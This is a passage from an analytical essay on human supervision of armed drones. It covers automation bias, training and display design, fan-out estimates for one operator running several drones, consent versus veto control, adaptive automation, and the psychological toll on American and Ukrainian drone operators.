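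Both ways of organising air defence have led to disaster at least once. Two accidents can't show which is safer, or whether automation bias is more common than algorithm aversion. Armed forces investigate when people die, but seldom write a report when a crew ignores a wrong label or accepts a correct one.

### What training can change

The West Point results make it plausible that training helps, but the kind of training probably matters. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve describes how a person changes while learning about AI, a short introductory course could make operators rely on it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Patriot's repetitive drills seem to have taught operators to approve quickly.

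Operators probably need practice with software that is sometimes wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An instructor could plant mistakes in a simulator, preferably ones the software makes in the field, such as drawing a target box around a plywood decoy. But planting too many would teach operators to reject software that is usually right.

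An operator with more automation bias can still let through fewer mistakes if the program is more accurate. Suppose one program is right 90% of the time and its operator catches half of its errors, so five mistakes in every 100 get through. Another program is right 99% of the time and its operator has stopped checking, so one gets through. The second operator is more complacent but kills fewer people by mistake. The danger is that the enemy will find a decoy that fools the better program, and its operator will not catch the errors.

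Training also needs feedback. Holbrook and colleagues' participants never found out whether the robot was right, and drone operators often don't find out what they hit. An army could record the software's label, the operator's own answer and what later footage showed. It might then find that the software is right about trucks 95% of the time at 100 metres in daylight and 70% at 400 metres at dusk. With similar figures for their own accuracy, operators would know when to switch to the software's answer.

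These figures would go out of date whenever the software changed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Boeing introduced new flight software on its 737 Max airliner without explaining the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Similarly, after an update to a drone's recognition software, an operator's trust may be well founded only for the old version.

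### What design can change

Designers can try to make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in a system that helped people plan healthy meals.

Asking people for their own answer first is not enough to keep them from deferring to the machine. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people committed to an answer first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Asking first might work better when people can check the picture again than when they have only a fading memory of a symbol.

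Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that designs work best when they encourage people to verify the advice independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For example, a display could help operators check an identification by showing a close-up of the vehicle beside pictures of the two types it most resembles, instead of "enemy truck, 94%". A declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 calls for training to reduce automation bias.

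An army could also keep the two judgements apart and attack only if both the operator and the software identify an enemy. If the operator who is right 72% of the time and the software that is right 90% of the time judge separately, both will mistake a civilian for an enemy in 0.28 × 0.10 = 2.8% of cases, compared with 28% for the operator alone and 10% for the software alone. But the drone would also spare about 35% of real enemies, compared with 28% if the operator decided alone and 10% if the software did.

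The protection is weaker if the operator sees the software's label before she gives her final answer. If she then gives way in 58% of disagreements, as the students did in the first drone experiment, the share of civilians whom both identify as enemies rises from 2.8% to about 7%, compared with 10% for the software alone. To prevent this, the system would have to record her answer before showing her the label. That takes extra seconds, and under heavy jamming she may lose the link before she can mark the target.

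## One operator supervising several drones

An operator who supervises several drones has less time to check each target. Armed forces want this arrangement anyway. In August 2026, Mukhina reported in *One pilot, five bombers* that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, was putting a single pilot in charge of a raid by five bomber drones to save manpower.

Lasar's Group flies heavy drones for Ukraine's National Guard. It began in 2022 without state money, according to Censor.NET's *If not for US paying for 2,000 drones, we would have halted*. Verkkouutiset's *Salamyhkäinen drooniyksikkö aiheutti rintamalla massiiviset tappiot*, which recounts a Wall Street Journal visit to the unit, describes a bunker where dozens of pilots attack Russian forces around the clock. The unit's commander, Pavlo Yelizarov, said it had to run like a McDonald's, with a large and constant volume of work.

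The main reason for giving one person several drones is that people are scarce. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes how Ukraine, which is outnumbered, increasingly uses machines to hold its front line. Pilots also take time to train, and several drones arriving together are harder to shoot down than one. But the arrangement saves manpower only if a unit has more drones than pilots. In 2025, most crews in Lasar's Group were idle because the state had paid for too few drones.

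"One pilot, five bombers" could describe very different jobs. The pilot might fly one drone while four others follow it, send all five along planned routes and watch for trouble, or find and approve a separate target for each. The last job is much harder, although the ratio of drones to people is the same.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of drones that one operator can supervise effectively. Researchers usually estimate it from two quantities, using a method that came from work on ground robots. Neglect time is how long a drone can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand what the drone requires, decide what to do and give the command.

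Suppose a drone can fly a search pattern for 120 seconds before it needs help, and each round of help takes the operator 30 seconds. After she has dealt with the first drone, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can help 120 ÷ 30 = 4 others. Counting the first drone, she can run five. In general,

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Designers can therefore raise the fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time. A better autopilot that doubles the neglect time to 240 seconds raises the fan-out to nine, and so does a better display that halves the interaction time to 15 seconds. A drone that needs constant steering has a neglect time of zero, so its operator can run only that one.

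Each drone needs 30 seconds of help in every 150, so five drones would take up all of this operator's time. The MIT report *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) cites research suggesting that operators should spend no more than about 70% of their time on interactions. That limit allows 105 seconds in every 150, enough for three drones with 15 seconds to spare.

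### Waiting times

The simple formula leaves out the time that a drone spends waiting for help. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish waits by their cause. A drone may wait while the operator works out what to do with it, which the interaction time already covers. It may wait in a queue because she is busy with another drone. Or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They add the queuing and the unnoticed waiting to the interaction time:

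fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the drones in the example wait 30 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from five to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

This version is a rough penalty for delay, not a law. It counts each second a drone spends waiting as a second of the operator's work, although she may be helping another drone while it waits. It is also circular, because the waiting time depends on how many drones she has. An army can't use the waiting time measured with three drones to predict what would happen with ten.

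Delays also matter more for some tasks than for others. An extra 30 seconds makes almost no difference to a surveillance drone circling over a road, but it causes a strike to fail if the drone has to hit its target within 20 seconds.

### How combat breaks the formula

The formula suits a quiet patrol in which identical drones send requests for help at regular intervals and the operator notices each one immediately. It also leaves out the work of switching between drones, when the operator has to remember where the next one is and what it was doing.

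Real drones are not identical either. Yurii Feniks of Lasar's Group told LB.ua in May 2026 that the unit had one aircraft with one communication system in 2022 and 2023, and now has four or five models with different systems. He says a pilot can be taught the differences between the systems in only a couple of hours. Remembering them during a raid, with two models in the air, is harder.

Neglect time also depends on what is happening around the drone. If jamming starts, a drone that could fly alone for two minutes may need help after 30 seconds. The table shows how quickly the number of drones one operator can supervise falls in an invented example.

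| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol, no waiting | 120 s | 30 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Quiet patrol with waiting | 120 s | 30 s | 30 s | 3 |
| Jamming, no waiting | 30 s | 30 s | 0 s | 2 |
| Jamming with waiting | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s | 1.5, so one |

The worst problem is that drones in combat tend to need help at the same time. A jammer affects every drone in the area, and drones that set off together on a raid reach their targets together. If five drones each need 30 seconds of help at the same moment, the last one waits two minutes before the operator starts helping it. At 25 metres a second, it flies three kilometres in that time. The operator's average workload doesn't reflect this delay, because ten idle minutes beforehand don't shorten the wait.

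Some problems also develop too slowly to attract attention. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope, which makes a robot's position error grow gradually. No single moment clearly calls for an alarm, so the operator may not realise that the robot is waiting for her.

Even a single drone can overload its crew. In 1999, a Predator, a large American drone, iced up over Bosnia and crashed. Mitchell and colleagues blame the crash on the extra work the ice caused, which made the crew too slow to respond.

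### The MIT experiment

Mitchell and colleagues tested waiting times by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Nine of the 12 were trainee or serving officers, but none had operated a military drone. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour missions, in which the drones had to destroy 19 targets at set times. The plan changed seven times in the easier mission and 13 times in the harder one, as targets appeared, threats moved and drones broke down.

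The drones flew themselves. The researchers varied how much help people had with the schedule and the weapons:

- Manual: a table listed the times, and the person armed and fired the weapons.
- Passive: a coloured timeline for each drone replaced the table.
- Active: the timeline also marked busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them.
- Veto: the software armed and fired by itself, after giving the person 30 seconds to stop it. This was management by exception.

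The four kinds of help made no clear difference to people's scores in the easier mission. In the harder mission, people with the veto version scored significantly higher than those with the active version, but not significantly higher than those with the manual or passive version. Drones also waited less with the veto version than with the others.

The active version was meant to help people manage their mental workload. People did worst with it because they tried to perfect the whole schedule. They could ask headquarters to delay an attack, and the chance of approval was about 86% if they asked 15 minutes ahead but only about 12% one minute ahead. They didn't know the odds, and they kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited. People with the manual version couldn't easily see upcoming busy periods, so they dealt with one problem at a time and did better than expected.

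Drones waited mostly because operators hadn't noticed that the drones needed help. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one, while queues accounted for only 5% and 11%. Faster commands would therefore have helped much less than better situation awareness. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a person can supervise only a limited number of drones, however autonomous the drones are.

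The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't show where the limit is because every participant supervised four drones. The evidence on awareness is also weaker than it looks. People who left drones waiting unnoticed had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89), but the researchers added 30 seconds of waiting time for every missed target, and missed targets also lowered the score, so part of the correlation came from the scoring method. The researchers had also planned to measure awareness by asking people questions during the mission. The answers didn't agree with the observers' ratings, and the researchers kept the ratings, which also took account of unnoticed waiting.

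Only three people used each version, so one unusually good or bad participant could have changed a group's result. The experiment is best used as evidence of how people get into trouble.

### Approval or veto

The MIT experiment did not test management by consent. In the first experiment by Heath Ruff and others, management by consent had given the best results for both performance and awareness, and manual control had become much worse as the number of drones grew from one to four.

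In a later experiment with two or four drones, the researchers found no significant difference between consent and veto in performance or workload, because people with a veto didn't use it as intended. When the software announced what it was about to do, they usually did it themselves before the time ran out, so veto in effect became consent. Mitchell and colleagues think these people may not have trusted the software, or may not have been evaluating its recommendations properly.

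Ruff's team then kept the number of drones at four and changed how long people had to object. Shorter time limits raised the workload and lowered performance, though consent and veto still gave about equal results. A veto is supposed to save the operator work, but the countdown also gives her a deadline she didn't set, and with four drones she may have several countdowns running at once.

The MIT results are similarly mixed. People with the veto version had less to do, yet they answered messages from their commanders about as slowly as those who armed and fired every weapon by hand, and they rated their workload no lower. The researchers suggest that keeping track of what the drones were doing took people with the veto version more mental effort.

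The veto version performed well in that experiment partly because the software was carrying out a plan that people had already approved. It did not have to recognise targets, so it could not mistake a lorry for a tank. Errors occurred when headquarters cancelled a target and the operator failed to update the plan. Operators destroyed seven such targets in the harder mission, out of roughly 36 opportunities, and one in the easier mission. The researchers say in their summary that the veto version had more of these errors, but the difference between versions was far from statistically significant, and people using the manual version also seemed prone to them.

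Veto makes sense for routine actions that do little harm if they are wrong, such as returning to base when the battery is low. Consent is safer when the action is irreversible and the information behind it can go out of date. In Ruff's second experiment, requiring consent didn't noticeably add to the workload.

### What simulations and field trials have found

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared the largest numbers of drones that a single operator had managed in earlier simulations, all of which automated the basic flying. The table gives most of the results.

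| Simulated vehicles | Who handled navigation | Who made mission decisions | Most per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Person | Person | 1 |
| The same with an autopilot | Software, with approval | Person | 2 |
| Drones in Ruff's experiments | Software, with approval or veto | Software, with approval | 4 |
| Strike drones | Software, with approval | Person chose from the software's options or approved its suggestion | 5 |
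| Munitions that search an area | Software | Software, with approval or veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software | Software, with approval | 12 |

Cummings and colleagues point out that the numbers settle at four or five when people approve the software's mission decisions, and rise to between eight and 12 only after designers introduce management by exception in navigation or in mission decisions. The table doesn't show that operators must give up approving attacks to run more than five drones, because the operators with 12 missiles had given up navigation but still approved mission decisions.

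Those missiles were also easier to supervise than most drones, because they flew one way and offered few choices. Cummings and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a maximum. They classified the degree of automation themselves, retrospectively, and most of the original researchers had used expert judgement to decide whether people were coping. A separate model, which penalised fuel use, missed targets and delays, predicted the best results with two to four strike drones and a marked decline beyond about five.

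Four drones can be too many for one operator who also has to communicate. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites a simulation of four surveillance vehicles in a safe setting, in which workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, especially when operators had to communicate.

Better displays may increase the number of drones one operator can supervise. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a headset that showed six professional drone pilots a miniature three-dimensional model of a site, with up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots could supervise five to ten drones and still keep track of the situation. With more, they stopped following the fleet and reacted to problems as they came up. However, the task involved no targets that could move or shoot, and the pilots had no attacks to approve.

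The largest field trials took place in OFFSET, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran until 2021. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and two colleagues reported on it in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* One commander directed more than 100 aerial and ground vehicles in a mock town. Body sensors suggested that the commander was overloaded at times, but only for a few minutes at a stretch, and the missions still succeeded.

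The commander could handle more vehicles than the limit of about five found in other studies because the job was different. The commander chose a prepared tactic for a group, such as surrounding a building, and the software worked out what each vehicle should do. In terms of fan-out, the commander interacted with a few groups. Giving a hundred vehicles six orders an hour in total is less work than making a separate decision every minute for each of four vehicles.

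Fighter pilots would supervise only a few drones, but they would also have their own aircraft to fly. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to accompany its fighters. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, gave a planning figure of two drones for each of 500 fighters. In a demonstration in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, an older drone that stood in for one of the new jets. The demonstration showed that the controls and radio link worked, but a planned exercise with one drone is weak evidence of how a pilot would cope with two during an air battle.

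Two drones is well below the four or five that people manage in simulations, but those people weren't also flying an aircraft. A fighter has a short neglect time in combat, so flying it takes up much of the attention that would be available for drones under the formula. Shillig and colleagues' helicopter pilots sometimes looked for one drone where another was. A fighter pilot who made the same mistake might send the wrong drone into an attack.

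Manufacturers usually announce that one person controlled several drones without saying what the person had to do. For example, Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports such a claim by an Israeli drone maker. Knowing that the software allows this is useful, but buyers would learn more from how many decisions the operator made and how many were right.

### Flying five drones and reviewing five attacks

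An operator who can supervise many drones in flight may be able to properly review far fewer attacks. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to examine a target and check for nearby civilians and friendly troops. If five drones each attack once in ten minutes, at well-spaced times, the reviews take 100 of the 600 seconds. If all five reach their targets within the same minute, the operator has time to review only three of the attacks.

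If attacks require the operator's consent, the other two drones don't attack. They circle if they have enough battery and the enemy lets them, or they miss their chance. If drones attack unless the operator vetoes it, those two attack without a proper review. Patriot crews had about 15 seconds to veto an attack, according to Cummings and colleagues. If five drones announced their attacks at once with the same limit, the operator would have three seconds for each.

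Target lock can let one operator supervise more drones, but with less review of each attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the software on one Ukrainian drone takes over for the last 500 metres. If the drone flies at 25 metres a second, the operator gains 20 seconds to attend to another drone. But if she does, she can't see someone walk up to the first target, even when the link is working and she could still call off the attack.

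An operator can also approve every attack while reviewing hardly any of them. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Robert Dunlap and others in which operators supervised four, six or eight simulated combat drones. The drones proposed plans that the operators could accept, reject or change. The proposals were usually right, and operators came to accept them automatically. With more automation, the operators destroyed more objects that they should have spared. Such over-reliance on automation is called automation bias, and a heavy workload probably makes it worse. Rebensky and colleagues cite research in which people under high workload relied on automation even when they didn't trust it much.

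A figure for fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, should come with a second figure for how well operators review attacks when the drones are armed. An army could measure the share of attacks in which operators looked at the target long enough to judge it, and how often they caught mistakes that instructors had planted. A unit might find that its pilots can fly five drones each but review only two attacks a minute.

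Staggering the attacks so that the five drones in the example arrive at least 20 seconds apart would let one operator review them all. But it would also warn the enemy and give them more time to shoot, and losing surprise may defeat the purpose of a raid. Drones that can circle safely out of range can wait longer than small ones with ten minutes of battery left.

Another solution is to add people only for the busiest moments. One operator could supervise five drones on the way to the target area, and two colleagues could join her to review the attacks. In a bunker with dozens of pilots, like the one at Lasar's Group, colleagues are nearby. This saves less manpower than a "one pilot, five bombers" arrangement would, but it still saves some if the flight takes an hour and the attacks take a minute.

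Sharing drones between operators also creates work, because the operators have to agree on who is responsible for which drone and tell each other what they have seen. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) describes a desktop simulation of how the work grows when several operators coordinate several remotely piloted aircraft. The fan-out formula leaves this work out. If each handover takes 15 seconds, a colleague who joins for a 20-second review spends nearly as long learning about the target as judging it. Two people can also each assume that the other has checked for civilians.

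### Software that takes over when the operator is overloaded

Because the operator's workload rises and falls, designers have also tried adaptive systems that take over tasks when she seems overloaded and hand them back later. The software may estimate her mental state from brain waves, heartbeat, breathing and eye movements.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Glenn Wilson and Chris Russell in which people identified targets for a combat drone. When body signals suggested overload, the system slowed the drone down. With the extra time, people hit more targets and missed fewer chances to release weapons. In combat, however, a slower drone might arrive too late or stay longer within range of enemy guns.

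The more general objection is that operators may not see why the software has taken over. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of drone swarms in disaster response and military operations, calls this asymmetric transparency. The system measures the operator more and more closely, but she can't inspect how it interprets the measurements or what makes it change the division of tasks. Longo warns that she may rely too much on the system, lose awareness or become unable to step in effectively.

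For example, an operator may have told two drones to watch a road while she approves an attack by a third. When her heart rate rises, the software classifies her as overloaded, takes over the routes of the first two drones, and moves one of them to save battery. She turns back to that drone and doesn't know why the road is no longer in the picture, so software meant to relieve overload has caused mode confusion.

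Longo recommends that operators be able to understand when and why the system shifts tasks, and to contest or override the shift. This is sensible but difficult, because an explanation takes attention that an overloaded operator doesn't have. A short message such as "Drone 2: software has the route" would take little attention. The system could give the full reason, with the measurements behind it, after the mission.

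Body signals are also an uncertain guide to workload, since a racing heart may mean overload, fear, excitement or too much coffee. Longo adds that software trained on typical people may misread someone whose attention or senses work differently, and take tasks away from an operator who is coping well. Commanders could also base promotions or discipline on data collected to prevent fatigue, which would give operators a reason to distrust the sensors.

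A simpler system could respond to something the operator can see, such as the number of drones waiting for her. If the software takes over navigation whenever three drones are waiting, she can predict when that will happen and practise with it. But the software wouldn't take over when she is exhausted and no drones are waiting. It also wouldn't count a drone whose problem neither she nor the software has noticed, and in the MIT experiment most of the waiting came from problems that people hadn't noticed.

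Designers can limit what the software may take over, whichever signal triggers the change. Overload is a good reason to let it handle the routes and batteries of five drones. But if it also starts approving targets, the operator no longer decides whether to attack, and she is least likely to notice this when she is overloaded. A safer design would delay the remaining attacks until she has time to review them, though it would miss some targets.

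## The psychological burden on drone operators

Some people claim that distance makes killing with a drone easy, because the operator is safe, sees only a small figure on a screen and makes no eye contact. If so, operators may kill too readily. Others claim the opposite, that the camera brings operators so close that the work may make them ill. An operator may watch a man for weeks, kill him and then have to examine his remains.

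### Distance and closeness

Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, gave the first claim its best-known label when he warned of a "PlayStation mentality". *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Jevglevskaja and Galliott, 2019) points out that writers who make this claim often rely on David Grossman, a US Army officer. Grossman studied accounts of killing in earlier wars and concluded that killing is harder and more traumatic the closer the killer is to the victim. He found no cases of psychiatric trauma or refusal to kill at distances so great that the killer needed binoculars, radar or a remote camera to see the victim.

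Grossman did this work before armed drones existed, and they don't fit his scale well. A bomber crew might see a city as a pattern of lights, drop its bombs and fly home. The crew of a Predator or Reaper, the large armed drones that the United States flew by satellite over Iraq and Afghanistan, could see one person clearly and often kept watching after a strike to assess the damage. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* (Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues) calls this a one-sided intimacy. The crew learns a man's daily routine and sees him with his family and friends, while he doesn't know the crew exists.

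Joseph Campo, a US Air Force colonel, interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members, and none thought the work was comparable to a computer game. The unanimity is impressive, though Campo's rank may have encouraged officers to give the answer that sounded respectable. Jevglevskaja and Galliott also quote a former operator who partly accepted the comparison. He said it was like playing the same level of the same game every day for four years, and that he once watched one house for a month, at least 11 hours a day.

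Part of the disagreement comes from failing to separate physical distance from familiarity with the target. A crew in Nevada that has watched a family for three weeks is physically far away but knows its victims better than most infantrymen do. A Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drone pilot may be five kilometres from a man he has seen for ten seconds. Grossman's scale, which is based on physical distance, would put the Nevada crew at low risk of psychological harm. If familiarity with the victims increases the harm, the crew would be at greater risk than the FPV pilot.

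### What the Air Force surveys found

The share of drone operators with symptoms of trauma is evidence of how well distance protects them. The best figures come from the US Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, compared two surveys of Predator and Reaper crews based in the United States, one on paper in 2010 and one online in 2012. The crews included pilots, intelligence coordinators, and sensor operators, who control the cameras and guide the missiles.

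Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a condition in which memories or dreams of a traumatic event keep returning for more than a month, and the person avoids reminders of it, feels numb and stays on edge. The surveys asked people to rate 17 symptoms from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), so the total could range from 17 to 85. A total of 50 or more counted as a high score. A separate 45-question form measured general distress, such as sadness, fatigue and trouble getting along with others.

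Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, appear to have used the same 2012 survey but scored it by the pattern of symptoms rather than by total score. To meet the criteria, a person needed at least one symptom of returning memories, three of avoidance or numbness and two of being on edge, each of at least moderate severity. A later study, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), covered 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time through their equipment.

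| Survey | Crew members | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 670 | High distress | About 20% |
| 2010 | 670 | PTSD score of 50 or more | 5% |
| 2012 | 1,094 | High distress | 10.7% |
| 2012 | 1,094 | PTSD score of 50 or more | 1.6% |
| 2012, scored by pattern | 1,084 | Full pattern of PTSD symptoms | 4.3% |
| Published in 2019 | 715 | Full pattern, under newer criteria | 6.15% |

The two results for 2012 differ because one is based on the total score and the other on the pattern of symptoms. About 17 people had a high total, and 47 had the full pattern. Someone who reports six symptoms at a moderate level and none of the others can have the full pattern but scores only 29, far below 50.

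The fall from 5% to 1.6% may have occurred because many people took the second survey before they developed symptoms, rather than because crews got healthier. In 2010, 64% of respondents had been in the job for more than two years, compared with 42% in 2012, and the pattern analysis found that people with more than two years in the job were more likely to meet the criteria.

The comparison groups suggest that PTSD is more common among drone crews than among noncombatants, but less common than among returning soldiers. In 2010, 2% of airmen in noncombatant jobs at the same base had high PTSD scores, less than half the rate for drone crews. The estimate for soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan was 12 to 17%. About 3.5% of American adults have PTSD in a given year. Norrholm and colleagues mention a general-population rate of about 9%, which is higher than the rate for drone crews, but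 that figure matches the American estimate for a whole lifetime, while the surveys asked about the past month.

About half of the crew members didn't answer the 2012 survey, and in special operations squadrons only 27% answered. If those with the most distressing memories avoided a survey that asked about them, the true rates are higher than reported. Medical records show PTSD in less than 1% of drone crews, but they miss anyone who doesn't ask for help.

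Some reported figures are much higher. In The Hospitalist, a French military psychiatrist says that nearly half of drone operators show signs of psychological distress, and the article cites a study in which 45.7% had at least one symptom. One symptom is a very low threshold for people who work nights. By contrast, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, found that average depression and anxiety scores among 41 Israeli drone operators were well below the level for a diagnosis. However, a low average can hide a few people who are very ill, and a group of 41 would include only a few such cases.

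The most recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), comes from Chinese military hospitals. It claims that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops. But its main figure for operators, that 8.2% of those in the US Army developed PTSD within two years, is lower than the 10 to 18% it gives for deployed combat troops. Norrholm and colleagues give 8.2% as the share of operators who received any mental health diagnosis over the same two years, so the PTSD figure is probably a mistake. The review is more useful on differences between jobs, with preliminary evidence that operators who carry out strikes have more moral distress and burnout than those who only watch, although their rates of PTSD may be similar.

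### Exhaustion, trauma and moral injury

A drone operator can be unwell from working too many nights, seeing something horrifying, or believing she has done something wrong. These problems need different remedies but are easy to confuse in surveys.

Exhaustion is the most common psychological burden on drone operators. In 2012, Chappelle and colleagues asked crews what caused them the most stress, and the crews mainly cited too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. Nearly two fifths worked more than 50 hours a week, and more than a third changed shifts every 30 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on an earlier survey in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots described high stress, again more often because of their schedules than because of combat.

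That earlier survey also included crews of the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. According to Live Science's *Drone Wars*, 25% of them showed clinical distress, meaning symptoms severe enough to interfere with work or family life, compared with 17% of crews of the armed Predator and Reaper. If killing were the main cause of distress, the armed drones' crews should have had the higher rate.

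Asking drone crews about their main sources of stress favours frequent events over rare ones. A crew member may have lost sleep to shift changes 200 times and seen a child die once. He could truthfully name the shifts as his main source of stress and still have nightmares about the child.

The symptoms of trauma and exhaustion also overlap. In the 2012 survey, the most common symptoms were feeling cut off from others, sleeping badly, irritability, poor concentration and loss of interest. All of these count towards the PTSD criteria, but a year of night shifts could also cause them. Disturbing memories are a better sign of trauma, and more than 65% of those who met the PTSD criteria had them. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to meet the criteria, but this doesn't show whether trauma or exhaustion was responsible, because longer hours mean both less sleep and more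 time watching the war.

Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, seen or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Norrholm and colleagues describe a Reaper sensor operator they call Tom, who guided a missile into a house after watching a man for several weeks. A wounded person then ran out of the back, carrying a small child who wasn't moving. Tom later had nightmares and intrusive memories of the child's body, and he avoided birthday parties. He also felt excessive guilt, and so had both PTSD and signs of moral injury from the same strike.

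They also describe Jane, who investigated drone accidents and unintended casualties by watching the recordings again and again. She had harmed nobody, but after three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and then began to have nightmares in which she was present at the events. She told her therapist that she couldn't have PTSD because she had only watched videos. But the current American diagnostic manual counts exposure through screens if it is part of a person's job. She improved after a few months of therapy in which patients deliberately confront their memories. Two cases can't show how common such injuries are, but hers is good evidence that watching recordings can cause them.

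More staff and steadier shifts would ease exhaustion and probably help many operators. They would do much less for Tom, who may sleep badly because of what he remembers. Treating his fear of the memories wouldn't necessarily relieve his guilt either, particularly if he thinks he deserves to feel guilty.

The evidence that drone operators suffer more than other airmen is mixed. Norrholm and colleagues cite several studies in which drone crews had more symptoms than crews of crewed aircraft. They also cite Kieffer and Stahlman's study of Air Force personnel from 2003 to 2019, in which pilots of both drones and crewed aircraft had fewer mental health problems than people in other Air Force jobs, but more trouble sleeping. Pilots must pass medical tests to get their jobs, so they were probably healthier to begin with.

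### Operators near the front

American crews were in no danger from the people they attacked, and many drove home to their families after a shift. Ukrainian operators work within range of Russian weapons, and Russian forces hunt them because images from their drones guide infantry and artillery. Pilots wearing goggles can't see what is happening around them, so some feel less safe without a partner.

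*UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026), published by the Ukrainian support organisation Veteran Hub, is the most detailed recent account. Between March and June 2026, the researchers studied 39 operators who had left the army within the previous two years, 32 of whom had flown strike missions. Most had spent a few days to two weeks at a time near the front. One had been at his position for nine months, with 21 days away, 14 of them in hospital.

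Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the screen did not make combat feel less real for all but a few of the veterans. One said he felt as if he "no longer had legs, but wings". Many shared a radio channel with the infantry and heard the screams and the news of deaths. *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale*, which relies on secondary sources, describes drone operators in Ukraine as physically and socially isolated. The veterans' accounts suggest that contact with other soldiers can be a burden as well as a comfort, because operators learn exactly who is dying.

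The interviews did not support the conclusion that striking the enemy had by itself substantially harmed operators' mental health. Many saw each strike as protecting their comrades, and some who had flown only reconnaissance missions wished they could have attacked. Operators found it hardest to be unable to act. They guided assault groups of men they lived with, and could miss an enemy soldier among the trees if he kept still. One watched on his monitor as Russian drones killed Ukrainian soldiers he couldn't help. Another flew a drone low over bodies to identify the dead.

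Individual veterans' accounts support both of the opposing claims. One who had served in the infantry said that shooting a person had made him shake and that killing with a drone was easier. Another thought of Ukrainian soldiers each time he struck a Russian, and found every mission hard. One veteran's reaction changed over time, and he described killing first with anger, then with excitement and finally with apathy, as part of the job. That change could be healthy adaptation or a sign of damage, and an interview soon after he left the army isn't enough to tell which.

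The finding that strikes did little harm is weaker than it sounds. To avoid distressing people, the researchers left out detailed questions about combat losses and traumatic experiences. They measured quality of life but not PTSD, and they excluded veterans who couldn't live independently because of their wounds. Everyone they interviewed had volunteered both for the army and for the study, and an operator who can't bear to talk about a strike probably wouldn't have answered the study's advertisement.

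Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) gives a cheerful account, but its sample is even less representative. Nine top pilots at a competition in May 2026 said they slept well and regarded their hits as necessary defence, but pilots who had broken down would not have been competing. This evidence cannot show whether 4% or 20% of Ukrainian operators have PTSD.

The American figures can't show how common psychological harm is among Ukrainian drone operators. Ukrainian operators face more danger and know more of the people who die, which should make their rates higher. But they are defending their own country, and many can name the comrades a strike protected, which may reduce their guilt. Some of the harm may appear only after the war, when they have time to think about it.

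### The moral buffer

Automation changes what operators do in an attack, which may change how responsible they feel. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, warned in 2004 that a weapon's interface could act as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do.

Her argument starts from the idea that people find it easier to hurt someone they can't see or hear. She drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. When the stranger was in another room, 65% went on to the highest voltage, compared with 40% when he was in the same room and 30% when they had to hold his hand on a metal shock plate. A screen separates a drone operator from the victim in a similar way. Software that recommends a target or carries out the attack adds a second kind of distance, because the operator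 can think of the decision as partly the computer's. Operators may then take less care over the decision, without noticing that they have left part of it to the computer.

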